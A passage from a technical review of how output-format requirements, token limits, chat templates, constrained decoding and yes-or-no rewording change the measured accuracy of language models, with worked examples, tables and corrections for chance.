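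Lim and Lim also deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. A model that picks permitted labels at random would score 25% on MMLU. The 17 models in this test averaged 23.3% with numbers but only 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals. Poor symbol binding cannot explain the shortfall, because there was no option text to bind the labels to.

Many models wrote numbers where the prompt asked for letters. Counting numbers as valid raises Llama-3.1-8B's valid rate on lettered MMLU-Pro questions from 15.0% to 91.0%. Phi-3's rate stays below 0.1%, and Lim and Lim do not show what it wrote instead. It may have habitually written "B." or "B. Kidney", which exact matching would reject. That could explain the near-zero rate, although Phi-3 had little trouble writing a bare number.

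At one point Lim and Lim attribute the preference for numbers to instruction tuning, but their comparison with base models suggests it starts earlier. Their MMLU-Pro figures imply that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.2% with numbers and 3.8% with letters. After instruction tuning, it scored 39.4% and 8.4%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not significantly improve results on average, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of valid letters from 15.0% to 79.1%.

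These failure rates are probably too high to generalise. In the tests on legal documents, the same Llama-3.1-8B gave an unusable label only 0.3% of the time. Lim and Lim don't report how many tokens they let the models write, or whether they put the prompts into the conversational format that instruction-tuned models expect. Either could account for some of the difference.

A prompt's wording also affects whether a model meets its requirements. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or JSON output. They wrote nine variants of each prompt. Three rephrased it, three added an unrelated requirement, and three changed a detail of the requirement or the task. Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of prompts for which a model meets the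 requirements in all ten versions, the original and its nine variants.

Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop among 46 models, from 58.0% on the original prompts to 22.2% on reliable@10, which requires passing all ten versions of a prompt. GPT-5, a much larger proprietary model, fell from 95.9% to 78.4%. Some drop is expected because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If Qwen had an independent 58% chance on each version, it would pass all ten only 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.4% of the time. It did so 22.2% of the time, so its failures cluster on particular requests, and wording explains only part of them. The rephrased prompts isolate the effect of wording better because they keep the requirements the same. Qwen met those requirements in the original and all three rephrasings 41.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for GPT-5.

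Sampling several outputs and rejecting bad ones made Qwen3-4B more reliable than Llama-3.3-70B, the most reliable open-weight model in the study. So the small model could often produce a compliant output, but not every time.

### Mistakes by the evaluator

Some failures come from the test software. The simplest mistake is setting the token limit too low. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, varying only this limit.

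| Token limit | Outputs cut off (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 99.1 | 4.85 |
| 256 | 59.2 | 51.55 |
| 512 | 3.0 | 92.04 |
| 1,024 | 0.2 | 93.18 |

Quadrupling the limit again, to 4,096 tokens, did not improve accuracy. Models that write out their reasoning before answering need more tokens. When Verma turned reasoning on with a 256-token limit, the reasoning used all 256 tokens, and accuracy was 8.4%.

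Some published evaluations have used token limits that were too short. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) tested four Gemma 4 models with a 256-token limit, which cut off 65% of the MMLU outputs. The parser still found an answer letter in most of those, presumably because the models had named one early. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), GPT-4o scored 98% on a familiar logical operation but only 44% on an invented one, because it wrote more about the invented one and ran into a 256-token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100% on the invented operation.

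The other common mistake is to use the wrong chat template, or none. A chat template is the pattern of special markers that separates the user's messages from the model's. Developers use one in instruction tuning, so the model may not treat a prompt with wrong or missing markers as a request. Even the right template can be incompatible with the scoring method. In Verma's test on 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B scored between 75.2% and 77.2% in three suitable set-ups. It scored only 21.1%, below the 25% expected by chance, when the software applied the chat template and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters at the very start of the reply.

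Log-probability scoring removed every unreadable output here, but it measured the probabilities of the answer letters at a point where the model may not have been about to give one. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so an evaluator who checked the method only on Mistral would have missed the problem.

A chat template and a token limit can also combine to cut off answers. In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), Llama 2 with its chat template often began with a phrase such as "Here is the answer for doc" and hit the limit before giving the answer. Cut-off outputs made up 53.6% to 68.8% of its errors, depending on how many documents the prompt contained. Leaving the template out is sometimes better, since applying it lowered accuracy for all six models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). Evaluators therefore have to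 test prompts with and without the template on a small sample.

### Size against training

The evidence is strongest for evaluator errors, because researchers changed a setting without changing the model, and scores moved by tens of points. The experiments with labels and wording are also interventions, but they show only that models are sensitive to such changes, not what in training caused the sensitivity. Wong and colleagues intervened on symbol binding but did not link it to any format failure. Removing an instruction shows that models have a default behaviour, but not that instruction tuning created it. The explanation for BioMistral's zeros is inferred from its outputs.

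None of these experiments varied a model's size while holding its training fixed. Comparisons within a family come closest, and they often favour larger models. On MMLU, the parser found no answer in 12.4% of outputs from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and 5.4% of those from the 31-billion-parameter model. Garg and Sagtani attribute most of these failures to the token limit. The small model wrote 50–65% more tokens than the large one on coding tasks. If it was also wordier on MMLU, some of the gap there came from the length of its outputs rather than a weaker ability to follow the format.

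Other families do not improve steadily with size. In Lim and Lim's tests, the share of valid letters rose from 7.1% in the 3B version of Qwen2.5 to 84.7% in the 7B version. Among the Llama models, it fell from 90.2% at 3B to 15.0% at 8B.

Mistral 7B's MMLU accuracy rose between v0.1 and v0.3 by 9 points with numbered options, 31 with letters and 37 with Roman numerals, although the model stayed the same size. Better knowledge alone should have helped about equally with all three, so most of the gain with letters and Roman numerals probably came from better compliance with the format. Lim and Lim did not isolate which change between the versions was responsible. But v0.3 complied much more often than v0.1 with the same 7 billion parameters, so size was not the main reason v0.1 missed the format.

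## What a format requirement costs when the model obeys it

An output can have the required form and still contain a worse answer than the model would have given in its own words. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries in JSON. When only the prompt asked for JSON, every output was valid and 91.5% had the right details. When the software also forced the output into the required structure, every output was still valid, but only 48.0% had the right details. All 104 wrong entries had the wrong duration. For a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model gave the correct date, time, person and topic but a duration of 180 minutes, and a calendar program would accept that entry.

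Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the loss as

format tax = accuracy with free-form answers − accuracy when a format is required

The loss from a format requirement should be measured as task accuracy without the format minus task accuracy with it. Otherwise the measured loss also includes right answers that the parser could not read. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) was an early study of such losses. Its formats had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer.

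The loss can arise because the prompt leads the model to write something different, or because the software blocks tokens the model would otherwise have written.

### How constrained decoding works

Before each token, the software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the format. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

P_C(t) = P(t) / Z if the format allows token t, and 0 if it does not

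Here P(t) is the model's own probability for the token, given everything before it, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. The model then picks its token from the new probabilities.

Suppose the photosynthesis prompt requires a single letter and nothing else, and only three tokens have any chance of coming first.

| First token | Model's probability | What would follow without the mask | Probability with the mask |
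|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | "It must be B" | 0 |
| A | 0.3 | 90% of the time, "A plant needs carbon dioxide, so B"; otherwise nothing | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 90% of the time, nothing; otherwise an explanation | 0.4 |

The mask removes "It", so Z is 0.5 and the other two probabilities double. After either letter, the mask allows only the end of the output. The model now answers A, which is wrong, 60% of the time. Without the mask, "A" was usually the first word of a sentence that ended in B.

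This happens because the mask checks only the next token. Software that compared complete valid outputs would give "A" alone a weight of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and "B" alone 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it would choose "B" 86% of the time. Calculating this exactly is impractical for real formats, so researchers approximate it by repeated sampling.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the mask cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if that answer fits the format and the prompt and prior reasoning stay the same. The probability of a complete valid answer becomes

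P_C(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

and no Z is greater than 1, so the result is never smaller than P(answer). In the example, the chance of a bare "B" rises from 0.18 to 0.18 / (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40.

However, the proof applies to output accuracy, which counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. In the example, task accuracy falls from 97% to 40% with the mask, because without it every response except a bare "A" reaches the right answer.

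### Separating the prompt from the decoder

Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models and four available only through their makers' APIs on MATH, GPQA and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They asked for answers in JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown. Each format had separate parts for reasoning and the answer, and models could write up to 8,192 tokens.

The researchers ran the same format-requesting prompt with and without constrained decoding to separate the effect of the request from that of the decoder. The accuracy loss from free-form answers to the prompt alone is due to the request, and any further loss with constrained decoding is due to the decoder. If the parser failed on an output, a second program searched the text for the answer, so the results are close to task accuracy.

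The table averages the changes, in percentage points, over the three benchmarks, the available formats and three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Change with the prompt alone | Change with prompt and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
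| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open-weight models, the fullest version of the prompt lowered task accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Constrained decoding raised the average rate of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Counting runs with and without constrained decoding separately, accuracy was significantly worse than with free-form answers in 72 of the 144 combinations of model, benchmark and format, and significantly better in 4.

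Some of the apparent tax came from scoring errors. On MATH, the original answer-finding program missed more correct answers in marked-up text than in free-form text. Replacing it with a language model as judge reduced the average tax on MATH from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

The decoder also caused larger losses in small models than its small average suggests. When SmolLM3 3B had to do its MATH working inside JSON, its score fell 11.9 points with the prompt alone and 22.8 points with the prompt and mask together. Qwen3 8B lost 9.1 and 15.6 points. SmolLM3 gained from some formats on GPQA, but its free-form score there was 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the gains are hardly a sign of better reasoning.

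Ray found a much larger drop in accuracy when the decoder enforced the format in three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Across five simple tasks, forcing the output into JSON raised the valid rate from 61.5% to 100% but lowered task accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. But Ray's JSON had a field only for the answer. Two-thirds of the unforced arithmetic outputs broke the format, and many of them may have contained working that the forced JSON did not allow. In a smaller test with four models, forced JSON scored 26.8% with only an answer field and 36.5% with a reasoning field added. JSON requested by the prompt alone scored 31.5%.

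The model only had to copy a number in the calendar task, so a lack of room to work through the problem doesn't explain its errors. The calendar result comes from one model and may partly reflect the decoding software. When Ray repeated the answer-only tests with a second decoding program, the Qwen models scored about the same, but SmolLM2-1.7B did not. SmolLM2 was also the only model in the main test that answered more accurately with the mask on.

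### Answering first and formatting second

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, doing them one after the other should reduce it. Lee and colleagues had each open-weight model answer the question without mentioning a format, then gave the model its own answer and asked it to rewrite that in the required form. The two-step method was significantly more accurate than doing both at once in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points.

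On MATH, the average loss shrank from 8 points to 1 for Qwen3 8B and from 10 to about zero for SmolLM3 3B, while Olmo 3 7B went from a loss of 7 to a gain of 1. On GPQA, Qwen3 8B ended up 7 points above its free-form score. Rewriting an answer shouldn't add scientific knowledge, so the scoring program may have missed some of the free-form answers, or the model may have picked a letter in the second step after failing to settle on one in the first. Either way, the free-form score is an unreliable baseline for measuring the tax on that benchmark.

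Turning on the models' separate reasoning mode raised accuracy more on average (9.2 points), but made it significantly worse in 11 of 72 comparisons. The two-step method is safer, although it roughly doubles the number of tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues also separated reasoning from formatting, using open-weight models on a task of joining the last letters of four names. Qwen3 1.7B scored 45.4% when it reasoned inside JSON under a mask. When it reasoned freely and a second step put the answer into JSON, the score was 67.3%, or 68.9% with a mask on the second step. Qwen3 8B scored higher inside JSON, with 78.4% compared with 73.5% in the masked two-step version. The second step always used Qwen3 32B, so the gains don't show what a small model could do on its own.

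The mask in those tests enforced JSON and also allowed only answers of exactly four letters, which ruled out some wrong answers in advance. Nguyen and colleagues found that restrictions based on what a possible answer looks like raised scores by up to 17.4 points, and helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone. Such restrictions are useful in a product, but they give the model part of the answer when the goal is to test its ability.

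A single pass can achieve a similar separation. The software lets the model generate without constraints until it is about to end its output, then turns on the mask so that the model writes the formatted answer. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), this method produced valid outputs every time and added only 5 to 20 tokens.

### The capacity account

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a format requirement reduces a model's performance more when the task leaves it less spare capacity. To write valid JSON, a model must keep track of brackets, quotation marks and the order of entries, using the same token-by-token process it uses for the mathematics. A model that solves the problems easily can do both, but one near its limit does worse at the mathematics. This fits a wider pattern in which task demands hurt smaller models more. In Lee and colleagues' results, the smaller Qwen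 and Olmo models also lost more performance than the larger ones from the same families.

Fan tested only proprietary models and did not use constrained decoding. The results therefore bear on small open-weight models only by analogy.

The main test used 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH. A short prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The JSON prompt, at 1,774 characters, also asked the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe a strategy, check every step and suggest another method. Because those extra demands could lower accuracy in any format, Fan wrote a prose prompt as a control, which asked for the same information under plain headings.

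| Accuracy (%) | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The extra content lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and putting that content in JSON lowered it by another 28. However, 49% of the JSON outputs reached the 2,048-token limit, and 45 of those 49 unfinished outputs were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% in JSON, higher than its score with the prose prompt. The token limit therefore caused most of the 36-point fall.

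GPT-4o mini's results are much better evidence for the capacity account. None of its JSON outputs reached the length limit, and raising the limit improved its score only from 34% to 36%. Its accuracy also fell as the JSON became more elaborate, from 58.3% with one entry for reasoning and one for the answer, to 47.1% with separate steps, and 36.3% with the full set of entries. The more elaborate versions were also longer and more deeply nested, so it isn't clear which feature lowered its accuracy.

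Fan also told the models to solve each problem in ordinary language before writing the JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, recovering about 80% and 87% of their losses. But the delayed version also asked for much less JSON. Haiku scored 90.3% with the simple two-entry JSON and no delay, so the shorter format may explain its whole recovery. The delay probably did help GPT-4o mini, which scored only 47.1% when it wrote JSON of similar complexity straight away.

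The claim that stronger models score no lower under a format requirement is also less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the detailed JSON test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable.

### Why the results for Haiku differ

Lee and colleagues found that requiring a format caused no drop in Haiku 4.5's score on MATH, while Fan found a drop of 36 points. The two tests differed in several ways.

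| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy with JSON | 92.9% | 52.5% |
| JSON required | Two entries | Seven main entries, most with several parts |
| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Problems | 500, of mixed difficulty | 100, all from the hardest level |

Haiku's accuracy collapsed when long JSON and long calculations had to fit within a short limit. Difficulty alone explains little of the loss, because Haiku solved about 90% of the problems in both tests when it could answer freely, and two-entry JSON did not lower its accuracy on Fan's hard problems. The long JSON alone did not cause the loss either, since Haiku scored 96.0% on the easier GSM8K problems with or without it. Once Fan raised the limit to match Lee and colleagues', the gap was 4.7 points, so the two studies barely conflict.

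This doesn't explain why the open-weight models lost accuracy. They lost it even with the simple two-part formats and the longer limit, where Haiku lost none.

### A null result for GPT-4o

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used causal inference to test whether the format itself changes a model's answers. They gave GPT-4o the same questions with free-form, JSON, XML and YAML instructions, and varied the rest of the prompt by having the model act as a chef, detective, judge or artist. They tested whether accuracy changed by more than chance would explain, and report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

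The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, across eight datasets and three formats, each counted at two thresholds of statistical significance. Some comparisons were too small to rule out a real effect. On a set of 40 questions about computer networks, accuracy was 25.0% with free-form answers and 33.0% with JSON, and this 8-point difference counts as no effect. The study is good evidence against the claim that a format requirement always makes answers worse, but much weaker evidence that it does no harm, even for GPT-4o.

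It also doesn't show that small models are unaffected by format requirements, because Yuan and colleagues tested four smaller ones on GSM8K and got different results. By the same count, format had an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios, six of them involving Llama-3.1-8B. JSON lowered that model's accuracy from 84.1% to 60.3%, even though the analysis included only questions where the model produced valid outputs. Excluding the other questions could understate the loss if models follow the format more often on easy questions.

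When the researchers included every question and counted invalid outputs as wrong, the number of scenarios with a format effect rose to 13. For Phi-3.5-mini, the drop with JSON grew from 3.0 to 16.8 points. Most of Phi's loss therefore came from invalid outputs, while nearly all of Llama's came from lower accuracy when it followed the format.

### Banning a comma

Even a rule that involves no special notation can make an answer worse. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven instruction-tuned models for explanations and advice in ordinary prose, then added a rule such as "no commas" or a ban on the word "the". In one example, the comma rule cut an answer from Llama-3.1-8B from 685 tokens to 297. When GPT-4o compared answers with and without the rules and rated how thoroughly each covered its topic, the rules lowered the ratings by 17%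 to 48%, depending on the model. In a check on three of the models, only about half of the factual claims in the original answers also appeared in the answers written under the rules.

Separating the writing from the formatting helped here as well. When the models wrote freely and then rewrote the answer to follow the rule, they kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when they followed the rule from the start. They could write long answers without commas, but usually didn't when the rule came with the question.

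The comma study involved no brackets or quotation marks, so the work of managing them cannot have caused the shortening. Lee and colleagues also found that 71% of structured outputs were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions, and that right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Shorter working could therefore account for part of the format tax, although the comma study did not measure accuracy on test questions.

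Base models showed no consistent loss under the same rules, which suggests that instruction tuning causes the problem. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found a similar split when they tested constrained decoding on 11 models. Base models often improved, while instruction-tuned models often did worse on text-generation tasks.

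## What happens to accuracy when the question is made simpler or binary

An evaluator who suspects that a JSON requirement is hiding a model's ability can drop it and ask a yes-or-no question. The photosynthesis question then becomes "Is carbon dioxide the gas that plants take in for photosynthesis? Answer yes or no." This changes several things at once:

- The model has fewer format rules to break, so more of its outputs are readable. It also avoids most of the format tax that Lee and colleagues measured.
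- It no longer has to compare four options or match its choice to a letter. Letters make some tasks much harder. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), scores on tasks that involve continuing a text dropped sharply when models had to pick a symbol.
- A random guess is right half the time, up from a quarter.
- The task itself is often different. The original question asks which of four gases is right, while the new one asks about a single gas and shows no alternatives. An A-or-B question keeps the comparison, but it is much easier with helium as the wrong option than with oxygen.

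A higher score is evidence that the format was hiding an ability only if the other changes can't explain it.

Shortening a prompt that is already binary is a smaller change and may not affect accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten mostly large models judge whether answers to 600 hard exam questions were correct. Accuracy was about the same with minimal and detailed prompts, but the share of errors in which a model accepted a wrong answer was 28.9 percentage points lower with detailed prompts.

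### How much guessing adds

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is

a = q + (1 − q) / k

Solving this for q gives the standard correction for chance:

q = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 50% is worth 33% after correction if there were four options, and nothing if there were two.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) lists scores for four Qwen2.5 models on puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects. Each puzzle has as many answer options as objects. The corrected scores are in brackets.

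| Model | Three objects (%) | Five objects (%) | Seven objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.6 (6.4) | 22.4 (3.0) | 22.0 (9.0) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59.2 (38.8) | 33.2 (16.5) | 34.4 (23.5) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.0 (55.0) | 45.6 (32.0) | 32.8 (21.6) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.8 (80.2) | 59.2 (49.0) | 45.6 (36.5) |

The 0.5B model scored 15 points higher on puzzles with three objects than on those with five, but correcting for guessing reduced the difference to 3 points. The 7B model still had a 31-point difference after correction. Puzzles with three objects are also easier to solve, but a model needs some ability to benefit from that.

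Unreadable outputs complicate the calculation. Take a hypothetical model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. With four options in JSON, 70% of its outputs are readable and the others earn nothing, so it scores

0.7 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.7 × 0.55 = 38.5%

With a binary prompt, all its outputs are readable and it scores

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

The score has risen by 31.5 points, although the model's knowledge is unchanged. If all the four-option outputs had been readable, the model would have scored 55%. So 16.5 points of the gain come from readable answers, and the other 15 come from a higher chance of guessing correctly.

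Even the 16.5 points are not all knowledge. They consist of 12 points for answers the model knew and 4.5 for lucky guesses that the parser can now read. A model that knows nothing at all would gain slightly more from the same change of prompt:

| | Knows 40% | Knows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, 70% readable | 38.5% | 17.5% |
| Four options, all readable | 55% | 25% |
| Two options, all readable | 70% | 50% |
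| Total gain (points) | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| Gain from answers the model knew (points) | 12 | 0 |

The size of the jump is therefore not very informative by itself. Correcting the binary scores for chance does separate these two models, giving 40% and 0%. With the four-option prompt, the evaluator has to correct the accuracy among readable outputs, 55%, which also gives 40%. Correcting the reported 38.5% would give only 18%.

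The share of the gain attributed to readable answers rather than easier guessing also depends on the order of the steps. If the evaluator first switches to two options while 30% of the outputs are still unreadable, the score rises by 10.5 points to 49%. Making the remaining outputs readable then adds 21 points.

All of this rests on several assumptions:

- The model knows the same 40% of answers under both prompts.
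- It would have been right equally often in its readable and unreadable outputs. Some small models' unread answers on ARC-Challenge were right only about as often as guesses.
- When it doesn't know, it guesses evenly among the options. A model that prefers "yes" breaks this assumption.
- It either knows an answer or has no idea.

A model with partial knowledge can score higher on binary questions than on four-option ones, even after correction for guessing. Suppose a model can rule out nitrogen and helium but can't decide between oxygen and carbon dioxide. On four-option questions like this, it would score 50%. If the choice is between the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong one, the model can rule out the wrong answer in two cases out of three and has to guess in the third, so it would score 83%. The correction lowers these scores to 33% and 67%, although the model's knowledge is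 the same in both tests.

Correcting for chance also magnifies random error. With 100 binary questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, which becomes 9.2 after correction. For the equivalent four-option score of 55%, the corrected standard error is 6.6 points. A binary test therefore needs nearly twice as many questions as a four-option test to measure the same knowledge with the same precision.

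### Task demands

The idea that a simpler test can reveal a hidden ability comes from research on children. A child may understand a word but fail a test because it requires speaking, remembering instructions or holding back a first response. Developmental psychologists call these difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to language models, informally defining a task demand as a feature of a task that creates difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning sums into word problems changes the task demands of an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

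They hypothesized that extra demands lower the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families. For each of four abilities, they compared a low-demand method with a high-demand one. They then used an interaction test to check whether the gap between the two methods depends on model size.

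| Ability | Lower demands | Higher demands | Does the gap depend on size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns in grids of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the missing digits | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Write the answer | Not significant |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read off the word's probability after the passage | Read off its probability after a prompt asking which word comes next | Yes (p = 0.005) |
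| Recognising grammatical sentences | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which is more grammatical and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" | Yes (p = 0.046) |

The lower-demand method generally gave better results, and the gap between methods tended to shrink as models grew. Pythia was the main exception, with a fairly flat gap in the two comparisons of writing an answer with choosing one. On grammar, Pythia and OLMo both stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing when they had to answer "1" or "2". Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the lower-demand method detected ability earlier in training, and the interaction between method and training stage was significant for both tasks.

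The one domain without a significant result used problems like this: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? The tempting answer is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. Larger models gave much more probability to the tempting answer than to the correct one. Small models gave slightly more to the correct answer, but they gave still more to other answers. A forced choice between two answers can therefore overstate a small model's ability on a problem it would almost never solve when answering freely.

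Guessing could also explain part of the results where models had to choose or write an answer. Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log odds, log(a / (1 − a)), without correcting for chance. Suppose a model writes the right answer only when it knows it, and otherwise guesses when given two options. The gap is then

log odds when choosing − log odds when writing = ln(1 + 1/q)

The gap is 3.0 for a model that knows 5% of the answers and 1.0 for one that knows 60%. It shrinks as models improve even though offering a choice reveals no hidden ability, and the same happens with more than two options. The significant result for digit patterns is therefore weaker evidence of hidden ability than it appears.

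The word and grammar results avoid this problem. Both grammar methods have the same 50% chance level, and the word test measures probability directly, so guessing doesn't affect it. These results are the study's best evidence that asking a model about language can hide what it has learned. But neither test compares a binary question with one that has more options.

None of the four tests measured whether a model follows format instructions, either. Hu and Frank used base models and mostly measured probabilities. When the models generated text, the researchers looked for the right digits before a closing bracket or read the answers by hand. The study supports the idea that test methods can underestimate small models, but it doesn't show that a binary prompt lets a model that can't produce JSON answer correctly.

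It is also unclear in advance which prompt is less demanding. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) notes that task demands are hard to define without knowing what makes processing difficult for a model. For example, a yes-or-no prompt limits the possible answers, which should lower the demands, but it also requires the model to judge a statement, which Hu and Frank class as more demanding than assigning the statement a probability.

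Searches found no direct replication. The closest later test compares probabilities with yes-or-no prompts, and its result points the other way. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) studied what people infer from a weak word. For example, someone who hears "The movie is good" may conclude that it is not excellent. Cho built 6,000 such items from 60 pairs of words and tested three Flan-T5 and three Qwen2 models, all instruction-tuned and none larger than 7 billion parameters. With one method, Cho checked whether "The movie is not excellent" was a more probable continuation than "The movie is excellent". With the other, Cho asked the model whether "The movie is good" implied "The movie is not excellent" and measured the probability of "Yes".

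The probability method gave lower scores in almost every case, the opposite of what Hu and Frank found. Larger Flan-T5 models usually did better with prompts, but Qwen2 showed no steady trend with size.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The continuation that Cho counts as correct contains the extra word "not", which tends to lower its probability. People also don't always draw these conclusions, and they infer "not hot" from "warm" less consistently than "not all" from "some", so a high score shows a preference for one reading rather than ability. In a second experiment, the models chose between two sentences, and the preferred sentence was always listed as number 1. Several Qwen2 set-ups got nearly the same high score for every pair of words, which would also happen if the model always answered "1". Hu and Frank avoided this problem by testing every pair in both orders. Cho's results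 still show that reading off probabilities does not always give the higher score.

### The same questions in different forms

Studies that put the same questions in several forms give a more direct answer. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank questions and open questions. They wrote three versions of each and counted a form as solved if the model got at least two of the three right. When a program couldn't read a true-or-false or multiple-choice answer, language models judged it instead. Format failures should therefore have had little effect on these scores for GLM4-9B:

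| Form | Solved (%) | After correction for chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7 | about 30 to 46 |
| True or false | 62.6 | 25.1 |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Open question | 26.6 | 26.6 |

After correction for guessing, true-or-false statements are no easier than open questions, although their raw scores are far higher. A model that guesses would still get half of the true-or-false items right under the two-out-of-three rule, so the same formula applies. The corrected multiple-choice figure is a range because the questions have different numbers of options, and because a guessing model may or may not repeat its guess across the three versions. Even the low end of that range is above the scores for the other forms. Seeing the right answer among the options seems to help GLM4-9B more than seeing a single statement does.

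Liu and colleagues also report that GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one of the four forms, which they treat as the share it can solve in some format. Guessing inflates this figure too, because a model that knew nothing would reach about 58% to 63% just by guessing on the true-or-false and four-option versions. GLM4-9B solved only 12.1% of the questions in all four forms, compared with 6.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.0% for the larger GLM4-32B.

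Fine-tuning on all four forms raised GLM4-9B's true-or-false score to 77.5%, or 54.9% after correction, while its score on open questions rose only to 34.2%. Judging statements may be a separate skill that the original model had not fully learned. Because language models wrote all the items, the fine-tuned model may also have learned to recognise how they write false statements.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, made a similar comparison with 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Llama-3 8B scored 75.3% when it wrote its own answer, 66.7% when it chose from five options and 80.0% on average when it judged whether a proposed answer was true. Correcting for chance lowers the last two scores to 58% and 60%. The binary form produced the highest raw score but revealed no ability beyond what the model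 had shown on the open question.

Another way to limit the effect of guessing is to score binary items in pairs. *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made two statements from each multiple-choice question, one with the right answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong answer. A model got credit only if it judged both correctly. Random guessing therefore earns credit a quarter of the time, the same as on a four-option question.

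| Model | MMLU, multiple choice (%) | MMLU, true-or-false pairs (%) | ARC-Challenge, multiple choice (%) | ARC-Challenge, true-or-false pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8 | 30.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4 | 54.7 | 89.5 | 69.4 |
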